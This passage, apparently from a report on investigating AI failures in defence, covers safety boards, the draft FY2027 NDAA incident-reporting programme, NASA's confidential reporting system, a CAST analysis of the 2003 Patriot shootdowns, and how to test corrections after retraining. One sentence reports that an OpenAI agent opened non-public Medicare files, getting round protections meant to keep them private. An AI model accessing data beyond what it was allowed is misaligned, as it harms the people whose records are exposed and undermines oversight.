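In the US military, a serious accident normally leads to two inquiries. A safety board tries to prevent a repeat. Its members can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the services may not use witnesses' confidential statements or the board's conclusions to discipline anyone. A legal investigation gathers its own testimony for use in discipline, compensation claims and the public account. Both inquiries can use flight data, photographs and wreckage, because these protections do not cover factual evidence.

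The Supreme Court upheld this secrecy in *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984). An Air Force pilot hurt in an ejection had sued the maker of the ejection equipment, and the court let the Air Force withhold confidential witness statements from the company. The equipment was conventional hardware, but the division should carry over easily to learned systems. Saved inputs, outputs and version numbers resemble flight data, while an operator's admission that he had stopped checking the screen resembles the protected testimony. But a full safety board usually follows a death or major damage, so a near miss like the one with the Chinese ship would probably not lead to one.

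### The Pentagon's repository and the fiscal 2027 bill

In 2023 the Pentagon published a responsible AI toolkit whose roughly 70 items included an AI Incident Repository. Staff would be able to review AI failures in it and use them to improve later systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong*. The department was still building the repository, and in the meantime the toolkit linked to a public database of AI incidents.

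It is unclear whether the repository ever opened. In June 2026 the law firm Wiley wrote in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* that no federal programme comprehensively monitored AI incidents. A limited internal database could exist, but an approving official could not rely on it to be complete.

The defence bill for fiscal 2027 would create such a programme by law. Under the House Armed Services Committee's May draft, the defence secretary would name one official to receive reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, put them into a standard form, look for trends and send out alerts. Each report would then go into one of three categories, depending on whether it needs a response locally, from the programme that runs the system or across the department.

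For a department-wide problem, the draft would make the secretary require a written corrective action plan and confirmation that any measures in it are in place before operational use continues. It also calls for a way to share logs, system data and model information quickly. Another section would require a registry of the version history and performance of AI systems on the department's shared platforms. If both sections became law, the "version" field in an incident report could refer to the registry's version history.

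The draft has gaps that matter for later authorisations. "Prompt" reporting could mean a day or a month. Before renewed use, the draft requires confirmation that people have carried out the measures, but not that the measures work. The annual report to Congress must give the number of reports and how the official categorised them, but it need not include how much the systems were used. A rise from 50 reports to 100 would look like a deterioration even if use had grown tenfold.

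Congress had not finished the bill by early December 2026. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. MeriTalk reported that this version still included the AI programme. GovInfo's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the official record of the House-passed version, lists the section number that the May draft gave the programme, but the details may have changed since May.

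In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reported that Majority Leader John Thune took a first procedural step on 3 December towards a package that might include the defence bill, while negotiations continued. One dispute, over whether to cut off funds for the war with Iran, is unrelated to incident reporting but could block the whole bill, including the programme. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, supporters will have to reintroduce the programme.

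### Protecting people who report

Many errors that belong in an operating record are at first known only to the person who made or noticed them. An analyst who deletes a chatbot's false answer, or sends it on and later realises the mistake, has little reason to tell anyone if the result is a reprimand. Aviation has dealt with this problem for fifty years through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for.

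The system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach in a similar way and narrowly missed the ground. The crew reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. No learned system was involved, but two commands that use the same chatbot could just as easily fail to pass on a near miss.

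The FAA first tried to collect such reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over in 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what happened, with the sender's name on a detachable strip. Analysts read the account and may phone the sender with questions. They then return the strip as proof of filing, remove identifying details and place reports in a public database.

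In exchange for the report, the FAA waives fines and licence suspensions if the person filed within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA has not found that person in violation during the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. It also removes only the penalty, so the FAA can still use evidence from other sources to pursue a case and record a violation.

Critics object that this weakens accountability. Two pilots can make the same mistake, and the one who files a report escapes suspension. Passengers may never learn who endangered them. With the military's privileged inquiries, bereaved families may know that a safety board reached conclusions but be unable to read them. Someone could also file a report mainly to protect themselves, once the authorities seem likely to find out anyway.

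The conditions answer part of this. They leave deliberate and criminal conduct open to punishment, and without protection a regulator would often have learned nothing and so could not have punished anyone. But this defence depends on the authorities being able to find the facts by other means. They can examine an aircraft's radar tracks, recorders and wreckage, but the developer of a hosted AI model may own nearly all of the evidence. If protection for reporting extended to the developer's logs, a company could keep its most damaging evidence out of a later legal inquiry by submitting it. A better arrangement would protect what people say about their own conduct and leave logs, model versions and test results available to any inquiry with the authority to ask for them.

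The House draft protects people who report in good faith, including employees of contractors and subcontractors. The Pentagon may not take action against them or their contracts on the basis of the report alone. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* warns that this may protect contractors less than they hope. Because of the word "alone", the Pentagon could still act on the same fault if a second source revealed it, much as the FAA can. The clause also restrains only the Pentagon, so an engineer at a supplier who reported her own company's model would have to rely on other whistleblower law if the company dismissed her.

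Confidential reports, such as those NASA collects, can show that a kind of mistake happens but not how often, because reporting is voluntary. If the number of reports doubles, there may have been twice as many errors, or a poster campaign may have persuaded more people to report. An AI programme modelled on aviation would still need logs and regular samples to estimate how often errors happen. It would also have to be more careful about what it removes from reports, because engineers can do without the reporting analyst's name but would have little use for a report that lacked the model version and the input.

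### How records fail in practice

The United States has long required reports of medical device failures, but the resulting record of AI is poor. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen, Stern and colleagues, 2025) examined the entries for AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2010 to 2023, covering 823 devices and 943 reports.

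That averages slightly more than one report per device, but a handful of products accounted for nearly all of the reports, and most devices had none. A device with no reports may have worked perfectly, or hospitals may have hardly used it, or doctors may not have realised that its answers were wrong. The database doesn't record how much each device is used, so a regulator can't tell which, and would be mistaken to treat an empty file as a good record. Many reports also left basic fields blank. MAUDE's categories suit failures such as a broken pump, but have no natural place for a model that becomes less accurate as a hospital's patients change. These devices include learned systems, so the findings apply more directly to the base's camera than lessons from aviation do.

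Late reports can also allow evidence to be lost. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files, and a report reached Australia's government only in September, at least two months later. Because such an agent is a learned system with access to tools, the important evidence would include its instructions, the addresses it visited and how it got past whatever kept the files private. Under a 30-day storage policy, most of that could have been deleted before officials heard about the incident. Those responsible for the files would also have had no reason to preserve their own server logs until then.

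A statutory deadline would not necessarily have helped. SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", chiefly events involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, and opening a private file is unlikely to qualify. The House draft's clause on leaving approved guardrails would fit the conduct well, but the draft's programme would cover only AI systems within the US Defense Department.

Some organisations have not decided whether they will collect the evidence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's responsible AI work on 14 October 2026. The GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different AI project. The projects' tasks included identifying targets and processing surveillance. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's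 *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI.

Ten of more than 300 projects are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole department. Some were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know who will monitor the system in service. But if nobody plans for monitoring, engineers may not build in the logging, and the first operating record will then lack data on inputs and exposure, however conscientious the users are. The principles encourage monitoring, but they come from a memo, which the GAO's review director distinguished from a binding department instruction.

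Military Times reports that the Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help with this, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The council through which different parts of the department share experience did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during the gap. The council still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

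The department agreed to write a charter and address the staffing shortage, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October. The shortage would limit what any new reporting channel could achieve, because someone has to read the reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting information about incidents does not in itself produce learning or reduce risk. At the 130 reports a day in the earlier GenAI.mil illustration, three people would each have to read more than 40 a day.

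## Finding the cause of a failure

Once the evidence is safe, investigators have to explain the failure well enough for someone to correct it. They can experiment on the camera's software because they have both the software and the picture of the ambulance. Accident investigators can rarely do that with a wrecked aircraft. But experiments only show which conditions produce the error. To learn why the base relied on the camera in those conditions, investigators have to interview people and read the approval documents.

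### The investigation in steps

The first step is to freeze the saved copy of the model and its surrounding software until the inquiry is over. If the supplier retrained the model halfway through, the error might disappear, and investigators couldn't tell whether the retraining or one of their experiments had removed it.

Investigators then replay the failure by feeding the saved picture through the frozen copy and checking whether it again returns the label "armoured vehicle" with the logged score of 0.91. If it does, they can study the error in that copy. Testing the parts separately also helps. If the model labels the original picture correctly on its own but the complete system doesn't, the fault is probably in the surrounding code, such as the routine that crops and shrinks each picture before the model receives it.

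Investigators then vary one condition at a time. They might remove the raindrops from the picture, dim the ambulance's headlights or replace the wet road with a dry one. Edited pictures can contain oddities of their own, so new photographs of the same ambulance on the same road are better evidence. Suppose that investigators take 100 photographs in each of four combinations, and the model makes these errors:

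| | Headlights off | Headlights on |
|---|---|---|
| Dry weather | 1 | 2 |
| Rain | 3 | 40 |

An investigator learns more by starting from the conditions of the failure than from a dry picture with the headlights off. With both rain and headlights, there are 40 errors. Removing the rain cuts them to 2 and removing the headlights cuts them to 3, so the failure depends on the combination. An investigator who starts with the dry picture and headlights off sees 1 error, which rises only to 3 with rain alone and 2 with headlights alone, and may conclude that neither matters.

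The fourth step is to search for similar inputs that also fail. Investigators can search the archive for large, pale vehicles in rain with their headlights on, and compare the camera's labels with the gate log. If 45 of 300 such pictures have wrong labels, the error rate for these conditions is 15%, which is more useful to an approving official than one strange picture. The search should include pictures that set off no alarm, because a search of the alarms alone would miss an armoured vehicle labelled as a lorry.

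To find out whether the guard could have caught the error, investigators can next show other guards the same display for the same few seconds, mixed in with ordinary cases, without telling them which is which. If 18 of 20 guards catch the error, investigators should examine the original guard's circumstances, such as a fogged window or a phone call. If only 4 do, retraining that one guard will achieve little. Guards in a test expect trouble, so the result probably overstates what they would catch at the end of a long shift.

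Finally, investigators examine why earlier checks let the error through. Suppose the acceptance test included 12 photographs of ambulances in rain, all with their headlights off. If the model mislabels 3% of such images, it has a 69% chance (0.97^12) of labelling all 12 correctly. The test would probably have missed this weakness, and it could not have found the much larger one with headlights on. Alternatively, the testers may have seen the errors and decided that the guard would catch them. Unless investigators find out which happened, nobody will know whether to improve the test or reconsider the guard's role, and the next version will face the same check.

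### When the replay does not reproduce the error

A replay may not reproduce the error because the system's output is partly random, as with most chatbots. Investigators should then repeat the input many times and report an error rate, even if the error never returns. For example, 300 runs without the error suggest a rate below about 1% under those settings. This is no reason to doubt a saved transcript of the original answer. Setting the temperature to zero makes the answers more repeatable, but it also changes the system under test.

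Investigators may not have the exact sensor data the model received. For example, the camera may have stored a compressed picture while the model received the full one. If the model now correctly labels the stored copy "ambulance", investigators can add small, realistic disturbances to it and see how often the error returns. Frequent errors suggest that the model was close to the border between two labels. If the error never returns, investigators should look for causes nobody recorded, such as a loose cable.

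A moving system is harder to replay than a fixed camera. A drone's next picture depends on where its software steers it, so if the replayed software turns left where the original turned right, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the drone would have seen. Investigators need a simulator to go beyond that point, and their conclusions depend partly on how realistic the simulator is.

The supplier may also have replaced the chatbot without keeping a copy, in which case tests on the new version are weak evidence about the old one. If the new version makes the same error, that suggests a shared cause, perhaps in the training data. If it answers correctly, the supplier may have removed the fault, or a slightly different question might bring it back. The accurate entry is then "cause undetermined", followed by the explanations that the evidence has ruled out and those that remain. Recording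 "no fault found" would mislead the next decision-maker.

### Classes of cause

The table sorts causes into six classes and gives the kind of evidence that points to each.

| Class | In the camera example | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | The supplier trained the model to miss as few armoured vehicles as possible and ignored the cost of false alarms | False alarms fall when engineers change what the training rewards, with the same photographs |
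| Missing or misleading training data | There were few photographs of ambulances in rain, or most armoured vehicles stood on wet ground | Adding or balancing photographs removes the error; changing the background changes the label |
| Conditions outside those approved | Someone used the camera at night | The time, place or task in the log doesn't match the approval |
| Faulty integration | A new routine shrinks pictures in a way the model never met in training | The model works on its own and fails inside the system |
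| Misleading display or training | The screen shows a score of 0.51 as "high confidence" | Other guards make the same mistake with the same display |
| Hostile interference | Someone puts a pattern on a van to produce a false label | The error moves with the pattern to other vehicles |

How a failure is classified can depend on the conditions the system was approved for. The camera's approval covers any weather, so a failure in rain points to the training data and to whoever tested the model. If the approval had excluded rain, the same wrong label on the same picture would have pointed first to whoever left the camera running. Hostile interference needs similar care, because identifying the attacker does not explain why the attack worked or why nobody noticed.

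Most serious failures belong to more than one class, so a reporting form should allow several to be selected. If it allows only one, people will tend to choose whichever is easiest to prove.

### Why "operator error" and "the model was wrong" stop too soon

An investigator who finds a real error, such as a guard's mistake or a model's wrong label, may be tempted to stop there. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes, calls this "root cause seduction". Organisations that believe in one root cause tend to fix symptoms and have the same accident again.

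CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP) is an investigation method that Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, set out in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. STAMP, her model of accidents, treats safety as a problem of control. A system has safety constraints, such as "crews must not fire on friendly aircraft". Software, crews, headquarters and planners form a hierarchy meant to enforce them, with instructions flowing down and feedback flowing up. Each controller acts on a picture of the situation, such as a crew's belief or a program's stored data, and accidents happen most often when that picture is wrong.

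To apply CAST, investigators name the hazard and the constraints, draw the hierarchy, set out the events and examine the physical equipment. They then work up the hierarchy, asking at each level what people were responsible for, what they did, what they believed and why their actions made sense to them at the time. Before making recommendations, they also look at communication across the hierarchy and at changes that gradually raised the risk.

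The course notes describe a Comair airliner that took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The aircraft had no faults, but the crew's airport chart did not match the taxi route during construction work. The airline had received a notice by fax and failed to pass it on with the flight papers, and a single tired controller was doing two jobs. A replacement crew would have faced the same conditions, which the obvious verdict of "pilot error" would leave out.

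### The Patriot system in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's air and missile defence system, made up of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In 2003, its computer classified objects on the radar using criteria that engineers had programmed. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was heading straight for them. Their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sent an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They launched a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.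 These details come from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry.

"Operator error" is a poor explanation, because the board found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. The board also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, so they could have prevented the accident. But the US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

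Blaming the software is closer to the truth, because its classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The board thought criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have would have been much tighter. But the software ran as its programmers intended, and a reply to the IFF challenge would have prevented the engagement.

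McCarthy (2013) applied CAST to this shootdown in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis supervised by Leveson. He found that the battery relied only on the encrypted "Mode 4" IFF signal to identify aircraft. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted signal, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. The battery also had no data link to its headquarters, so it could not receive identifications from other radars. When Mode 4 failed, the battery had no other means of correcting the computer's classification.

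The British board had to infer the fault in the Tornado's IFF. A ground check before take-off had been satisfactory, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered a challenge during the mission. It ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the equipment off, which left a power failure as the most likely explanation. The board also found that some power failures might produce no warning in the cockpit. This is a reasonable way to handle a fault that investigators can't replay, and the board recommended more research into how the equipment fails.

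Two American accounts help with the higher levels. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, published a summary of its study of Patriot in the war. The other account is by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for over 35 years and led the Army's study of the human factors in the shootdowns. The table combines the accounts of the Tornado accident in CAST's format.

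| Who | Responsibility | What went wrong | Why it made sense at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot crew | Fire only on real threats | Fired on the Tornado | The display showed an incoming missile, no IFF reply came, and they had about a minute |
| Tornado crew | Identify themselves as friendly | The aircraft sent no IFF reply | The switches were set correctly and the cockpit probably showed no warning |
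| Those who deployed the battery | Give it codes and a view of the wider airspace | It worked alone, through a radio relay, without Mode 1 codes | Its communications equipment was still on its way from the US |
| Airspace planners | Keep returning aircraft away from Patriot fire | The route ignored the batteries' positions | The board mentions a breakdown in planning and communication but gives no reason |
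| Army trainers | Prepare crews for false alarms | Taught generic threats and trust in the system | Heavy missile attacks leave little time for human decisions |
| Those responsible for IFF | Make identification reliable | Left a known weakness without a lasting fix | Unexplained |

The last row matters most for authorisation. Mode 4 performed very badly in the war, and the Defense Science Board wrote that this was no great surprise, because the same weakness had appeared in many training exercises. Its task force was "puzzled" that the problem had never received enough support for a robust fix. Explaining why would have taken more than an inquiry into one aircraft's power supply. Investigators would have needed to find out who received the exercise results, what those people could have paid for, and whether anyone told the officials who approved Patriot's use near friendly aircraft.

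The setting also made trusting the computer more dangerous. Patriot's automatic operation and training suited heavy missile attacks, but the war involved 9 ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. If the criteria had wrongly matched one friendly flight in 1,000, a rate chosen only for illustration, crews would have seen at least four false missiles for every real one, even if the system detected every real missile.

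### The F-16 and the F/A-18

In another incident, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the battery targeted it, according to FlightGlobal. The Defense Science Board adds that the attackers believed the battery was an enemy surface-to-air missile system. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* says the Patriot tracked the fighter by mistake. The short public accounts don't establish why the battery tracked the aircraft or what the pilot knew about Patriot positions. They do show that friendly aircraft also endangered Patriot batteries, a risk that an inquiry limited to Patriot's firing decisions would have missed.

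On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), a precaution taken after the Tornado accident contributed to his death. Commanders had told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, which gave people time for a second look before the system could fire, but the computers stayed in automatic mode.

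The system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the system was in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile's own seeker detected no ballistic missile at the end of the track and homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

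Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles, the obvious software fix after the Tornado incident, would not have prevented this launch, because the computer's error was different. The two cases are more alike at the higher levels, because both crews had learned to trust the computer's classifications, acted on a false one, and had no easy way to check it.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks this was hindsight bias, since the clues are much easier to pick out for someone who already knows the target was an F/A-18. A reprimand would also have left the same order and automatic response in place for his successor. Hawley suggests that the director either didn't know what mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. A CAST investigator would therefore ask whether the display showed the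 mode clearly, whether anyone had tested the standby procedure, and how the Army had taught it.

The Army had some warning of these problems. When it first fielded Patriot, it told units in its guidance not to use automatic mode. That mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit. According to Hawley, success in the 1991 Gulf War made the Army more confident in automatic operation, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. The Army then reduced operator training and used less experienced crews. Some of the same kinds of incident also occurred in operational tests before 2003.

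Hawley has a personal stake in this account, because in 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about automation. It was not published until 2005, but he says a senior technical specialist on the investigating team read it and told him it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot. Hawley concedes that his field predicts the kinds of error much better than their number or timing. The Army could have used his warning to justify better training and more cautious use, but not to estimate how many aircraft it would lose.

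### What carries over to learned systems

The British board could read Patriot's classification criteria and judge them too broad, and investigators of the 1991 Patriot failure at Dhahran could trace it to the software's timekeeping. With a learned classifier, investigators have to rely on the experiments described above. The upper rows of a CAST table, which cover people and organisations, need much less adaptation. Crews can still trust a trained model too much, headquarters can deploy it without a data link, and officials can ignore its results in exercises.

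Some developers could prepare for a CAST inquiry. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends STPA, a related method that engineers use before an accident, for the most capable AI models. Investigators could start work sooner by reusing the resulting diagram of controllers and feedback. They should treat it as a draft, because an investigation built on it may miss any link the engineers forgot, such as analysts at one headquarters passing chatbot answers to another.

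*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) still treats STAMP's usefulness for AI systems as an open question, and warns that people may mistake a detailed analysis for proof of safety. CAST also has no obvious stopping point, since there is always a higher level to examine, and a list of eight contributing factors doesn't show a risk owner which to correct first. One workable rule is to stop at the level that can change the condition behind the failure. For the Tornado's missing warning light, that was whoever controlled the aircraft's design, and for Mode 4 it was much higher.

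CAST also doesn't establish who contributed to a failure and how much, which courts and insurers need to know. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes certified records for groups of AI agents, points out that liability requires this information, whereas CAST is deliberately limited to explaining why and how the failure happened. The paper suggests using the same factual record for two separate analyses. This resembles the American military's division between safety boards and legal investigations.

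### The drone boats of 2025

Accidents with US Navy drone boats show how little outsiders may learn about a cause. In August 2025, BNN Bloomberg carried a Reuters report on two accidents during naval tests. In July, off California, one unmanned boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, another boat hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic made one of the boats and BlackSea Technologies made the other. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, so the impact itself is well established.

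A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention. DefenseScoop first reported the accident, and four unnamed people described it to Reuters.

The explanation has much weaker support. One unnamed person with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to a mixture of software failures and human error, including communication failures between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment, and the Pentagon didn't answer questions about the cause. Two other unnamed people said the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. L3Harris said it stood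 behind its product. A pause after an accident is a sensible precaution and doesn't establish that the company's software caused either accident.

If the single source is right, faulty integration is the leading type of cause, and each company's software might still pass its own tests. The report doesn't say whether the software was learned or programmed, so these accidents aren't evidence about trained models in particular. "Human error" is as vague here as it was for Patriot. For the capsized boat, an investigator would want to know what command reached the engine, whether the towing crew could cut its power, and who decided it was safe to tow the boat while its engine could start. For the collision, the investigator would want the second boat's record of what its sensors detected ahead, and would want to know why it was still moving while officials worked on the stalled boat.

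## Correcting the fault and checking the correction

The people who run a system can often make it safer before anyone knows why it failed. On the afternoon of the near miss with the ambulance, the base commander could ban the camera's use in rain, weeks before investigators establish that the failure requires both rain and headlights. Choosing a lasting correction takes longer, and showing that it works can take even longer.

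### Choosing a correction

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard from 2012, sets an order of precedence for dealing with a hazard. Engineers should first try to remove the hazard by choosing a different design. If that isn't possible, they should alter the design to reduce the risk, then add safety devices, then add warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and engineers should avoid relying on those alone if the hazard could kill or severely injure someone. Unlike procedures, the higher options keep working when people are tired, distracted or forgetful.

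The table applies this order to a learned system, from the strongest correction to the weakest.

| Correction | In the camera example | Place in the standard's order |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a function | The label "armoured vehicle" no longer sets off an alarm | Removes the hazard |
| Narrow the operating conditions | A rain sensor switches the labels off | Alters the design |
| Add an independent check | The alarm sounds only if a weight sensor in the road also registers a heavy vehicle | Adds a safety device |
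| Retrain | Engineers add photographs of ambulances in rain | Alters the design, but see below |
| Warn, or change the instructions | A light on the display comes on in rain; guards must look twice before acting | Adds a warning, a procedure or training |

Withdrawing a function is the surest correction, but the base also loses its benefits. Without the alarm, a guard might not notice a real armoured vehicle until it reached the barrier. The commander therefore has to compare the danger of keeping the faulty alarm with the danger of having no alarm.

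Narrowing the operating conditions is a strong correction only if the equipment enforces the limit. A notice telling guards to ignore the camera in rain is a procedure, so it belongs at the bottom of the table, even though the approval might be worded "not for use in rain" in either case.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has several times restricted the conditions in which its cars can drive while engineers worked on a permanent fix. In one case, its cars could slow for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy, and every affected car had the change by 20 April 2026, according to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026). NHTSA also records that Waymo restricted freeway driving because the software could take a car into a closed construction zone at speed. In November 2026 California barred Waymo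 from the state's freeways after a series of such incidents, and the company stopped driving on freeways across the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

An independent check needs to fail for different reasons from the system it checks. A second model trained on the same photographs would probably mislabel the same ambulance. Rain and headlights don't affect a weight sensor, but it makes other errors, such as missing a light armoured vehicle.

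Retraining changes the design, so it would rank second under the standard. I have put it below the independent check because its effects are much harder to verify. An engineer can test a weight sensor with a few lorries, but nobody can tell what retraining has changed by reading the model.

New instructions are a weak correction and can create new ways to fail. For example, the order to keep Patriot launchers on standby, issued after the first shootdown of 2003, contributed to the death of the F/A-18 pilot. But instructions are usually the quickest correction available, so it makes sense to issue them on the first day and replace them with something stronger later, provided that nobody records them as the final correction.

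### Why retraining is hard to verify

Suppose engineers add the ambulance picture, correctly labelled, and nine similar pictures to the training data. After retraining, the model labels all ten correctly and passes a replay of the original incident. But it may have learned incidental details of those ten pictures, such as a puddle in one corner, without getting much better at recognising ambulances in rain.

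Testing the model on new photographs would reveal this. The old model made 40 errors on 100 photographs taken in rain with headlights on. If the retrained model makes 33 errors on 100 new photographs of the same kind, the engineers have mostly taught it the answers to ten photographs. If they retrain it on 2,000 varied photographs and the errors fall to 4 in 100, they have much better evidence that they have corrected the fault.

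Retraining can also damage behaviour that was fine before. Suppose the second attempt cuts the camera's error rate in rain from 30 per 1,000 vehicles to 10, but raises the rate in dry weather from 1 per 1,000 to 3. These are the expected errors over another six months with the same traffic:

| | Vehicles | Errors with the old model | Errors with the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry weather | 45,000 | 45 | 135 |
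| Rain | 5,000 | 150 | 50 |
| Total | 50,000 | 195 | 185 |

The engineers have removed two thirds of the errors in rain, but the total number of errors has barely changed. In dry weather, the camera now exceeds its approved limit of 2 errors per 1,000, which it used to meet easily. A desert base would get three times as many errors with the corrected version as with the original.

A small regression test could miss this. With 1,000 dry-weather photographs, the retrained model should make 3 errors on average, but there is about a 20% chance that it makes one or none and so looks no worse than the old model. With 5,000 photographs, the old model should make 5 errors on average and the retrained model 15, and the chance that the retrained model makes 5 or fewer is about 0.3%.

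If engineers keep retraining a model until it passes the same test, they may end up with a model that suits that particular test. This can happen even if the model was never trained on the test photographs, because the engineers have used them to choose between versions. The UK Ministry of Defence guards against this in JSP 936 by requiring three separate sets of data: one for training, one for the developers' own tests, and one for a separate team that verifies the result.

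### The minimum test

In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence requires testing of both the old and the new behaviour of updated AI, to show that the update achieved what its developers intended and had no unwanted effects. It also requires projects to involve users in testing after retraining, which matters for the camera because a guard might notice that the new version's alarms come a second later.

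For a correction that follows a failure, I would treat the following four tests as the minimum.

1. **Replay the original event.** The engineers should use the complete system and run the old version beside the new one. If the old version no longer fails either, the replay has not recreated the event and proves nothing about the correction. With a chatbot, they need to repeat the question many times.
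2. **Try fresh variants.** Someone other than the engineers who did the retraining should collect inputs that resemble the original but played no part in the training. For the camera, that means other ambulances, heavier and lighter rain, and different headlights.
3. **Run a regression test.** Both versions should process the same large set of ordinary inputs, and the engineers should look at every answer that went from right to wrong. Two versions can have the same number of errors but make them on different vehicles. Results for each condition should be separate, since an average would have hidden the damage in dry weather.
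4. **Monitor the new version in use.** At first it can run alongside the old version without controlling the alarm, so that its errors do no harm. When it takes over, the interim restrictions should stay until it has handled an amount of traffic that someone fixed in advance.

Monitored use is slow because the conditions that matter may be rare. The archive search in the investigation found 300 large, pale vehicles in rain with their headlights on, 45 of them mislabelled. If the new version then classifies 50 such vehicles without an error, it has almost certainly improved, because the chance of that at the old error rate of 15% is about 3 in 10,000. But the result is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%, about thirty times the approved limit.

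These tests also apply to corrections other than retraining, because an added rain sensor can stick and a new alarm rule can silence real alarms. Programmed changes are usually easier to trace than changes made by retraining, but the 1991 Patriot failure is a reason not to rely on that.

### Closing the loop

Engineers in defence and aerospace track corrections with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS, for which the US military issued a standard in 1985. Each failure gets a number and an owner. Investigators analyse the failure, a review board approves a correction, engineers carry it out, and someone checks the results in later tests or use. The loop is "closed" because the results go back to the board, which returns the failure to the investigators if it recurs. Reporting schemes often stop before anyone checks the results, as the House draft on AI incidents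 does.

For a learned system, a board could reasonably close an item when:

- investigators have found the cause, or have recorded it as undetermined and listed the explanations that remain;
- the correction has passed the four tests;
- every affected unit has the correction, or has stopped using the function;
- the new version has completed its monitored use without exceeding the error limit;
- the owners of other systems that use the same model have received the findings; and
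- someone who did not design the correction has signed the closure.

The board can close an item whose cause is undetermined if the correction works whatever the cause was, as withdrawing the function does. It has much less reason to close the item after retraining, because nobody knows what the new training examples should have been.

Boards are under some pressure to close items early, because a long list of open items looks bad in a progress report and a supplier may not get its final payment until the list is empty. A board can reduce this pressure by allowing a middle status, such as "corrected, under observation", which gives the engineers credit for their work but shows an approving official that the evidence is incomplete. The board should also reopen the old item when a failure returns. If each recurrence gets a new number, one unsolved problem will appear in the record as several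 solved ones.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

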